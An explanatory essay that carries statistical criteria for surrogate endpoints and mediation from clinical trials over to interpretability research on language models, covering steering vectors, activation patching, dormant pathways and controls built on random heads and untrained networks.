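Prentice started from a definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, treat as the first step towards a formal statistics of surrogates. A surrogate is valid for a given treatment and outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put this into symbols. Let Z be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for placebo), S the surrogate and T the clinical endpoint. Write f(T) for the distribution of outcomes among all patients and f(T | Z) for the distribution among patients with a given treatment. The definition is then:

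f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. To make this testable, Prentice gave four criteria that researchers can check against trial data:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
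4. For someone who already knows the surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

We call the last condition the capture criterion because statisticians say that a surrogate meeting it "captures" the treatment effect. In CAST, extra beats met the other three conditions: the heart drugs suppressed them, the drugs changed the death rate, and extra beats predicted death. Extra beats failed the capture criterion because, among patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, those who kept taking it were more likely to die than those who did not.

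The capture criterion matters because of how the outcome in each arm of a trial breaks down. It is an average over the possible values s of the surrogate:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S = s, Z) × f(S = s | Z)

The treatment, Z, appears twice on the right-hand side. If the surrogate captures the effect, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing how many patients have each surrogate value.

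However, a treatment that changes the surrogate does not always change the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial example with 500 patients in each arm and a surrogate with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. The numbers of patients at the three levels are 50, 300 and 150 without the treatment, and 150, 100 and 250 with it. The treatment reduces the number at the middle level and increases the numbers at the other two by equal amounts, so the effects on the outcome cancel and 280 patients have it in each arm. Such cancellation is impossible with a surrogate that takes only two values, and Prentice's criteria are then equivalent to the definition.

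### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

Buyse and Molenberghs also apply the criteria to a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug was harmful. About 54% of patients taking it had the outcome, compared with 38% on placebo, so the drug multiplied the odds by 1.93. Among patients with the same surrogate result, it multiplied the odds by only 1.44, and this remaining effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

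A real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a trial of 190 people, so a non-significant result does not show that the surrogate captures the effect. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, point out that the criteria can reject a bad surrogate but never confirm a good one, because confirming one would require proving that an effect is exactly zero.

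In 1992 Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed measuring the size of the remaining effect instead:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect)

The total effect is the difference in outcome between the arms, and the adjusted effect is the difference between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. If a drug improves an outcome by 0.40 in total and by 0.10 after adjustment, the surrogate explains 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 75%, of the effect. In the eye trial, where the calculation uses log odds, the figure was 45%.

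The 95% confidence interval around the 45% estimate ran from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same results, it would still have run from 22% to 75%. According to MacCormick and colleagues, the interval is wide unless the total effect is more than about four times its standard error. Few trials produce such strong evidence, and investigators who already had it for the clinical endpoint would have little need for a surrogate.

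Values such as 435% are possible because the measure is not really a proportion. Suppose the total effect is again 0.40 but the adjusted effect is −0.10. The formula gives 1 − (−0.10/0.40), or 125%. This can happen if the drug has a benefit of 0.50 through the surrogate and a harm of 0.10 through some other route. Comparing patients with the same surrogate value removes the benefit and leaves the harm, so the formula divides a benefit of 0.50 by a net effect of 0.40. A value of exactly 100% is also ambiguous, because the drug may have no other route to the outcome or may have two others whose effects cancel, as in Fleming's example of the diabetes drug.

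### Adjusting for a surrogate and holding it fixed

The capture criterion compares patients who happen to have the same surrogate value, while mediation concerns what the drug would do if someone held the surrogate at that value. The two can differ whenever something else, such as general health, affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers still often read the criterion as a statement about mediation. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) words it as a requirement that the surrogate fully mediate the effect, and *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* presents the criteria as building on causal diagrams of full, partial and absent mediation.

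Suppose half the patients in each arm are robust and half are frail. The surrogate is a score with one point for being robust and one point for taking the drug, and it has no effect on survival. Frail patients who don't take the drug have a 40% chance of surviving. Being robust adds 30 percentage points to that chance, and taking the drug adds another 30. The total effect of the drug is therefore 30 percentage points, none of it through the score.

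If doctors could fix everyone's score at 1, the drug would still save as many lives, but an analyst who adjusts for the score will reach the opposite conclusion. Only untreated frail patients score 0 and only treated robust patients score 2, so the arms overlap only at a score of 1. The treated patients with that score are all frail and the untreated ones are all robust, and both groups have a 70% chance of surviving. The adjusted effect is therefore zero, and the surrogate appears to explain 100% of the benefit.

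The error can also go in the opposite direction, making a drug appear to have a harmful side effect when it has none. Suppose the chance of survival is 30%, plus 20 percentage points for each point of the score and another 20 for being robust. The drug now works only through the score and raises survival by 20 percentage points. At a score of 1, treated frail patients have a 50% chance of surviving and untreated robust patients have a 70% chance. The adjusted effect is −20 percentage points and the proportion explained is 200%, although mediation is complete.

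Randomization does not prevent either error, because it makes the two arms alike at the start, while the analyst compares subgroups defined by something that happened after treatment began. MacCormick and colleagues list the failure to allow for such common causes among the main weaknesses of Prentice's criteria.

### The surrogate paradox

Even perfect mediation does not guarantee that a drug that improves the surrogate will help patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as the case in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In CAST, the standard example, the likely reason is a harmful side effect, but the paradox can also arise without one.

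Imagine 100 patients and a drug that affects survival only by changing whether a patient has a certain antibody. The antibody harms nobody. In 50 patients, the drug causes the antibody to appear, but their survival does not depend on it. In 30 patients, the drug removes the antibody, which was keeping them alive. In the other 20, the drug changes nothing.

| Patients | Antibody without drug | Antibody with drug | Survivors without drug | Survivors with drug |
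|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | Yes | No | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 | 50 have it | 70 have it | 75 | 45 |

The drug raises the surrogate, an antibody, by 0.20 on average, but survival falls by 0.30. A doctor who checked each link separately would be reassured, because the drug makes the antibody more common and patients who have the antibody survive more often than those who lack it, both without the drug (50 of 50, against 25 of 50) and with it (45 of 70, against none of 30). These facts don't show that the drug helps, because it raises the antibody in one set of patients while the antibody protects another.

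A trial that measured survival as well as the antibody would reveal the problem. Among patients with the antibody, all survive without the drug but only 64% survive with it, so the capture criterion fails. But when a surrogate has more than two levels, meeting the capture criterion is not enough. Suppose survival is 10% at a surrogate level of 0, 80% at a level of 1 and 90% at a level of 10, with or without the drug. If 100 patients start at level 1 and the drug moves 80 of them to level 0 and 20 to level 10, the average level doubles from 1 to 2 while survival drops from 80% to 26%.

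MacCormick and colleagues list three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the danger: whether the treatment might harm patients by another route, whether a common cause might explain why the surrogate predicts the outcome, and whether the treatment might move the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate helps. Researchers can seldom answer the last question from trial data because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. They therefore consider a range of ways in which the unseen outcomes could relate to the observed ones and credit the surrogate only with what it would explain in the worst case.

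Interpretability researchers are in a much better position because they can run a model on the same prompt with and without a steering vector and see what changed. A vector that improves the average score may still backfire on some inputs, as the drug does in the table. A gain of 10 correct answers in 100 might mean that steering corrected 10 answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected 30 and made 20 wrong. Both fit the claim that the vector controls the behaviour on average, but the second would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the vector strengthens a variable the model always uses in the same way. Averaging the proposed mediator can also mislead. A vector adds the same amount to every input at the point where it is inserted, but a variable several layers later may rise on some inputs and fall on others.

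### Blocking the mediator

Doctors can get closer to holding a mediator fixed by giving a treatment together with something that blocks the route through which it is thought to work. For example, naloxone blocks the receptors on which morphine acts. If a new painkiller stops working in people who also take naloxone, the pain relief probably depends on those receptors. The tryptophan experiment by Delgado and colleagues had the same design, with the depleting drink as the blocker. The results of such experiments are seldom clear, because the blocker may have other effects and may block the route only partly.

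In a neural network, a researcher can hold a variable at exactly its untreated value. Suppose a steering vector goes in at layer 10 and the proposed mediator is the activation along some direction at layer 15. The test takes three runs on each prompt:

1. Run the model without steering and record the mediator's value.
2. Run the model with steering.
3. Run the model with steering, but reset the mediator at layer 15 to the recorded value.

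If the behaviour scores 0.30 in the unsteered run, 0.70 in the steered run and 0.40 in the blocked run, then blocking removes 0.30 of the total effect of 0.40, or 75%. This is calculated in the same way as the proportion explained, except that the effect remaining after the block replaces the adjusted effect. But here the researcher sets the mediator instead of comparing inputs that happen to share a value. The prompt is identical in all three runs, so its difficulty or subject cannot be a hidden common cause. Precision is also less of a problem than in trials, because running another thousand prompts takes little compute.

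The result can still exceed 100% if other routes from the steering vector push the behaviour the opposite way. If the behaviour changes only when two variables both change, blocking either one removes the entire effect, and a researcher who tested them separately would credit each with 100%. In long answers, once steering has changed a word, the steered and unsteered runs are processing different text, and the recorded values no longer match position by position. Scoring a fixed answer or a single next word is safer.

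The blocking test is uninformative when the steering sets the proposed mediator directly. Li and colleagues added a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. If the proposed mediator is the activation of those heads along that vector, resetting it subtracts what the researchers added, so blocking necessarily removes 100% of the effect. A random vector that happened to change the model's answers would also pass the test, so passing it provides no evidence about truthfulness.

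To learn anything, the researcher has to test the next variables downstream. A researcher who claims that these heads represent truth should specify how later parts of the model use that information, for example that a particular later head uses it to suppress popular misconceptions. The researcher can then leave the steering in place and hold that later head at its unsteered value. If the answers stay truthful, the improvement came by another route, such as a general change of tone. The downstream variable also has to be narrow, because resetting the entire residual stream at a later layer, at every position in the text, would undo any earlier intervention regardless of the mechanism.

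### A pathway that the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can succeed through a variable that plays no part in the natural computation. Their first example is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes the three hidden values (x, 0, x), and combines them using the output weights (0, 2, 1):

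output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The network returns its input. The first hidden unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The second unit has the largest output weight but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third unit.

Now take another input, x′, and patch its activation into the run on x along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This direction mixes the first two units equally and leaves out the third, so a patch along it should have no access to the part of the network that carries the input. The hidden state (x, 0, x) has a component of x/√2 along this direction, and the hidden state for the other input has a component of x′/√2. Replacing the one with the other adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

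patched hidden state = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

patched output = 0 + 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The output is exactly what the network would have produced for the other input. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction carries the network's information about its input.

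The patch combines a unit that differs between the two inputs, which gives the patch something to transfer, with a second unit that can change the output. Patching the first unit alone doesn't affect the output, and patching the second alone replaces zero with zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit dormant and this kind of route a dormant pathway. They also prove that an equal mixture of two such directions produces the largest effect, so a method that searches for the most effective patch will tend to find that mixture.

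Blocking individual units shows which one carries the patch's effect. If the researcher keeps the patch but resets the second unit to its usual value of 0, the output returns to 1. Resetting the first or third unit to its original value leaves the output at 5. The whole effect therefore runs through the second unit, which never varies when the network operates normally. The test establishes mediation but also gives a reason to doubt that the network naturally uses this pathway.

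### The experiments on names and facts

The same thing seems to happen in real language models. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but did not seem to contribute.

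Makelov and colleagues nevertheless looked for the position signal inside that MLP. They used distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts. They tested each direction on sentences with new names, places and wording. They mainly measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means the model favours the wrong name.

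An MLP has many directions that can act like the first unit in the toy network. This one maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore split the learned direction into a part that the output weights map to zero and a part that affects the output, and patched along only the second part. If the direction carries a signal that the layer passes on, removing the first part should make little difference.

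They ran a similar comparison in the residual stream after layer 8. Every part of the residual stream can affect something downstream, so they kept the part that three of the name-copying heads read.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its output-relevant part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
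| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part read by the name-copying heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, nearly all of the effect survived when that part was removed. Makelov and colleagues also measured the MLP's contribution to the signal that the name-copying heads read. Normally this contribution barely distinguishes the two name orders, but after the patch it distinguished them strongly, with the sign reversed.

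Another experiment further weakens the case that the MLP carries the position signal. Makelov and colleagues built a substitute MLP with random weights and trained a direction inside it. They left the real MLP running and added to its output the change that patching the random one produced. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name even more than patching the direction in the real MLP had. Random weights contain no learned knowledge of name order, so a successful patch in this layer cannot be evidence that the layer has any. In terms of Bayes' rule, the test is very likely to be passed even if the hypothesis about this layer is false.

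Makelov and colleagues expect the same result wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction among its hidden values will track the signal. Its output weights can write in almost any direction, so changing the hidden values along some other direction can reproduce the signal's effect on the residual stream. A search can produce the result just by combining these two hidden directions.

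Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along learned directions could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction that affects the output. They also studied ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. In layers 20 to 35, intervening along a single direction could closely approximate ROME's edits. Removing the ignored part of that direction reduced the success score below 0.001, where a score of 1 means that the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. This may explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from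 a successful edit that the layer held the fact.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the charge that such directions are illusions. They first apply the test to the toy network. Both sides accept that the third hidden unit, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input. The output changes only with movement along (0, 2, 1), so the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along this part raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction keeps 20% of its effect and so fails the test.

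That figure depends on leaving the output-relevant part at its reduced length. The code of Makelov and colleagues rescales it to length one, and the patch then gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but incorrectly say that it would make the direction look worse. Their broader objection still holds, though. The toy network has a single output, so the output-relevant part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also lies along (0, 2, 1), and after rescaling it gives 5 as well. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, so the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. Neither version of the test can pick out the right direction in this network. The test is more likely to do so in an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions usually have different output-relevant parts, but a low score there still doesn't prove an illusion.

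Wu and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect false alarms. A model's hidden values vary with its inputs, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the dimensions that the next step ignores. A direction that accurately describes how the model represents something will therefore usually have a component in those dimensions. They consider a dormant pathway a fact about the network's geometry, and think well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure".

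They also question whether the name experiment found anything worth explaining. The patch along the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas their own studies with the method often reach around 85%. They consider the reduction in preference a poor substitute for the share of answers switched, because it can be large when nothing important has changed. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same.

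This example does not resemble the experiment very closely. GPT-2 Small normally favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction on the same logarithmic scale lowers that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since the model spreads the signal over several heads and three such shifts together would reverse the answer. The graded measure seems more suitable for a claim about how a computation is distributed across a network. Counting switched answers is better for judging whether the direction alone controls the behaviour, and by that measure it hardly does.

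The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained this way only has to make the model return one particular answer, and that many directions could probably do that. They would instead train on many facts and test on others. The success of these patches is therefore weak evidence about how the search method performs when researchers use it properly. This weakness does not affect the name experiment, which used held-out sentences, or the comparison with ROME, which did not involve the search method.

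The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they switched about 70% of answers by intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, but about 4% by intervening on one in the MLP. Like Makelov and colleagues, they conclude that the MLP carries little or no information about name position and that the attention heads supply it. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

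They still disagree about what makes a pathway part of the natural computation. Wu and colleagues show that the toy network has an equally accurate description in which the supposedly misleading direction does carry the input. Rotating the hidden values gives three units that contribute x, −x and x to the output. In this description, the network holds several copies of its input, two of which cancel, and the patch changes one of those two without changing the other. The layer 8 MLP might likewise contain two position signals that normally cancel.

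Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They think it unlikely in GPT-2, because exact cancellation between strong signals should be rare and would have to occur in practically every MLP between two communicating components. They also treat attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units, because the two tend to do different work, and so think an explanation should not mix their activations freely. These are reasonable grounds to doubt that the model naturally uses the MLP direction, but they depend on a view about which descriptions of a network are plausible. In the toy network the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so no patching experiment could decide between them.

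## Testing whether the behaviour changes when the proposed mediator is left alone

A blocking experiment forces the proposed mediator to keep its untreated value. Researchers can instead look for cases where the treatment happened not to change the mediator, and check whether the outcome changed anyway. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, it should prevent none among people whose blood pressure it doesn't lower. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin turned this idea into a formal criterion for surrogates.

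### Patients whose surrogate would not change

Frangakis and Rubin began with potential outcomes. As Weir and Taylor explain, each participant in a two-arm trial has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and investigators observe only one. S(1) is the surrogate value a participant would have with the treatment, and S(0) is the value without it. Y(1) and Y(0) indicate whether the participant would fall ill with and without the treatment, respectively (1 for yes, 0 for no).

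Patients with the same pair of values, S(1) and S(0), belong to the same principal stratum. A surrogate that is either present or absent gives four strata: patients who would have it with or without the treatment, patients who would have it in neither case, patients who would have it only with the treatment, and patients who would have it only without. The treatment can't change a patient's stratum, because the pair already covers both possibilities. A stratum is therefore like age or sex at the start of the trial, and *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that treatment remains randomized within it. The capture criterion compares patients by the surrogate value they ended up with, so randomization doesn't protect its comparisons in the same way.

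The total effect of a treatment is an average over two kinds of patient:

total effect = p × (effect where S(1) = S(0)) + (1 − p) × (effect where S(1) ≠ S(0))

Here p is the share of patients whose surrogate the treatment would not change. If the treatment works only by changing the surrogate, it can neither help nor harm these patients, so the effect multiplied by p must be zero. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call this condition average causal necessity and require it at every surrogate value s:

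P(Y(1) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s) = P(Y(0) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s)

They also ask for average causal sufficiency, which means that any large enough change in the surrogate comes with a change in risk.

Causal necessity alone is a weak requirement. The drug that removed a protective antibody from 30 patients satisfies it, because survival didn't change among the 20 patients whose antibody status stayed the same. The criterion is also met by default when a drug changes the mediator in every patient. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, the drug raised everyone's score by one point, so the score would satisfy causal necessity even if it had no influence on survival.

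The criterion is difficult to check in patients because investigators don't know which stratum each patient belongs to. In the antibody example, 70 treated patients have the antibody. The drug caused it in 50 of them, and the other 20 would have had it anyway, but a blood test can't distinguish the two groups.

Gilbert and Hudgens found a partial solution for trials of HIV vaccines. Almost nobody has an immune response to HIV without being vaccinated or infected, so S(0), the response without the vaccine, is known for nearly everyone. The unknown is how people in the placebo group would have responded to the vaccine. To predict this, investigators take a measurement at the start of the trial, estimate how it relates to the response in the vaccinated group, and apply that relationship to the placebo group. They can then estimate how protection varies with the size of the response. If causal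 necessity holds, the vaccine should not protect people who would have no immune response to it. The estimate relies on the assumption that, among people with the same response to the vaccine, the baseline measurement is unrelated to the risk of infection.

### Running a network twice on the same input

In a neural network, a researcher can observe both potential outcomes by running each prompt with and without the intervention and recording the proposed mediator and the behaviour both times. Activations are continuous, so the mediator will seldom keep exactly the same value, and the researcher has to choose a tolerance for counting it as unchanged. One reasonable choice is how much the mediator varies across rewordings of the prompt that keep its meaning.

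Suppose a steering vector moves the mediator on 700 of 1,000 prompts and raises a behaviour score by an average of 0.40 on those prompts. If the score hardly changes on the other 300, the result fits causal necessity. If the score instead rises by an average of 0.30 on those 300, the total effect is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.37. About a quarter of this, 0.09, comes from prompts on which the mediator did not move, so the mediator can't account for the whole effect, though it may account for part of it.

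Passing this test doesn't prove mediation, because the vector might move some other variable on the same 700 prompts. For instance, questions about disputed facts could trigger both a change in the model's estimate of truth and a more cautious tone. Blocking the mediator can separate these explanations, so it is best to run both tests.

Like the blocking test, this test is uninformative if the steering vector sets the mediator directly, because the vector then changes the mediator on every prompt. The researcher again needs a mediator further downstream that the vector changes on some prompts but not others.

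A stronger criterion is that no intervention elsewhere should produce the behaviour while the mediator stays the same. This applies only to claims that the mediator is the sole location or route. Ezetimibe lowers LDL cholesterol without blocking the enzyme that statins block. This disproves the claim that blocking the enzyme is the only way to lower LDL, but it is not evidence against the usual account of how statins work. Similarly, a successful edit at another attention head can refute a claim of uniqueness without showing that the original steering vector worked by a different route.

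### Wang and Veitch's random heads

Wang and Veitch compared edits at chosen and random locations, using the truthfulness experiment of Li and colleagues as their example. Working with Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, they used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. For comparison, they drew 16 heads at random and repeated the draw 16 times.

The first test used Li and colleagues' simple method, which builds each head's steering vector from its average activations on true and false answers. Steering at the chosen heads produced a much higher product of truthfulness and informativeness than steering at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

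Wang and Veitch noticed that the same activations determine both which heads to choose and which vectors to add, so this result is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it looks. If a head's activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones, the difference between its two averages is mostly noise. Steering may then fail because the vector is poor, even if a better vector at the same head would work.

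They therefore searched for the best edit at each location. In simplified notation, the two methods add these quantities to the residual stream:

simple edit: α × Wθ

optimized edit: (a · o) × Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W contains the weights that map those outputs to the residual stream. In the simple edit, θ is the steering vector and α is its fixed strength. In the optimized edit, b replaces θ, and the product a · o sets the strength separately at each token. Wang and Veitch trained a and b on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a set margin. To confine an edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others. They also trained an edit without this restriction to estimate the best achievable result.

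At the 16 chosen heads, the optimized edit did about as well as the unrestricted one. Wang and Veitch also optimized edits at the same random heads where the simple method had failed, and these were often just as effective. Without that comparison, the result at the chosen heads would have looked like excellent evidence for the location.

Editing 16 heads may give an editor too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. At 5 of them, an optimized edit worked as well as the unrestricted one. None of the five had high probing accuracy. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of all heads, or roughly 200, would work. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be between about 100 and 400.

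This refutes the claim that only one head can control truthfulness. It also gives a rough likelihood ratio for success at a single head named in advance. If intervening on the correct head succeeds 90% of the time and intervening on a random head succeeds 21% of the time, the ratio is about 4.3. That is some evidence for the named head, but a researcher who began with 1,024 equally plausible heads would still give it only about a 0.4% probability of being correct. For sets of 16 heads, the ratio is closer to 1 because random choices often succeed.

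The only advantage of editing the chosen heads was a slightly better score on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, which compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they do not consider the difference rigorous evidence of location even in that sense.

### What a successful edit elsewhere leaves open

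All the heads write into the same residual stream, so many of them may be able to add a vector that causes later layers to produce truthful answers. The optimized edit also adds information from thousands of labelled answers. Its success at a random head might show only that the head is a convenient place to control the model. Without the edit, the model might never use that head for truthfulness, just as GPT-2 Small does not seem to use the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found.

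This does not weaken Wang and Veitch's main conclusion, that a successful edit is poor evidence of location. But they go further when they say that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". The unmodified model could still rely on a small set of heads, even though an editor can control it from hundreds. Testing this would require examining the natural computation, for example by removing the chosen heads' usual contribution.

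It is also unclear whether the edits at random heads changed the chosen heads' activations, since Wang and Veitch do not report this. An edit in layer 5 changes the input to every later layer, so it may affect a chosen head in layer 14. The edit might then produce truthful answers through the chosen heads, in which case causal necessity would hold. An edit in a later layer can't affect an earlier head at the same token, but once it changes a word the model writes, every head processes different text from then on.

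A related problem is that the optimized edit can still use a to read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Setting b to zero controls only which heads the edit writes through. The strength of an edit at one random head can therefore depend on the output of a chosen head in the same layer. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be constant, but they let it vary because they wanted the best edit.

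A follow-up experiment could settle these questions by editing random heads at a constant strength, holding the chosen heads at the outputs they have without any edit, and scoring fixed answers so that the text stays the same. If the edits still shift the model towards true answers, they do not need the chosen heads. If the effect disappears, the random edits were working through the same mechanism as edits to the chosen heads.

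### Steering vectors that behaviour cannot distinguish

Even at a single location, more than one steering vector might produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base this argument on the null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the output. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector v to a layer is approximately linear:

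output ≈ unsteered output + α × Jv

The Jacobian matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each activation. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding n to v makes no difference. For example, if a layer has three activations and the outputs depend only on the first two, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) steer the model identically, although they point in very different directions. A researcher can't determine from the output which of them represents the concept.

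Whether language models have such directions is less certain. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the example of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a layer with 4,000 activations. With so many more outputs than activations, nothing forces any direction to have exactly zero effect. The argument then needs directions with almost no effect, and because J changes with the prompt, their effect has to stay that small on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 dimensions matter much in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they base these estimates on how the activations vary, and pushing the activations along a direction in which they seldom vary could still change the output a lot.

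Their experiment tested vectors for formality, politeness and humour, each built from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They generated text with the original vector and with the same vector plus a random vector orthogonal to it, then scored each trait using word lists and stylistic features. The difference in scores, measured by Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.2 as negligible.

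A small difference is informative only if the added vector was large enough relative to the steering vector. The added vector had a length of one, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not state the lengths of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has a length of 10, adding a vector of length one at right angles increases its length to √101, or about 10.05, and turns it by less than six degrees. The original and combined vectors are then nearly the same, so similar results would be expected. If the steering vector also has a length of one, the turn is 45 degrees and the test is much more demanding.

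It also matters whether steering changed the traits at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give an effect size for steered text compared with unsteered text, but they report that the random vectors, added on their own, were 96% to 101% as effective as the steering vector. This is hard to reconcile with the null-space explanation, because a vector with no effect on the output should leave the model unsteered. If the percentages compare raw scores, the most likely explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. If they compare gains over the unsteered model, the random directions steered about as well as the learned ones and so were not in the null space.

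The remaining evidence is no more favourable. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected scores under the two versions to correlate strongly across outputs, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation in the generated text could explain the low correlations, and would also make a real difference between the vectors harder to detect. On Qwen, random orthogonal vectors with the same length as the steering vector shifted the raw output scores about as much as steering did, so most of these directions affect the output.

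Mathematically, a successful steering vector need not be the only one that works, but the experiment does not show how large the set of equivalent vectors is. A better experiment would first demonstrate a clear steering effect and then add orthogonal vectors of comparable length. In Li and colleagues' random-direction control, the truthfulness score barely rose, which suggests that many replacements would fail.

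### Control runs on untrained networks

Researchers can also test what happens without the proposed mediator by using a network that can't contain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

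The paper describes a similar result for BERT, a language model, with randomly initialized weights. Although the model was untrained, some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe trained on those activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe result is harder to dismiss this way, because even random weights pass on information about the words in a review, which a probe can learn to use.

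An untrained network therefore gives a better baseline than chance does. A researcher can apply the whole method to the trained network and to B networks with random weights. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The random networks certainly lack the mechanism, so the method's success rate on them estimates the probability of success without the mechanism, a term in Bayes' rule.

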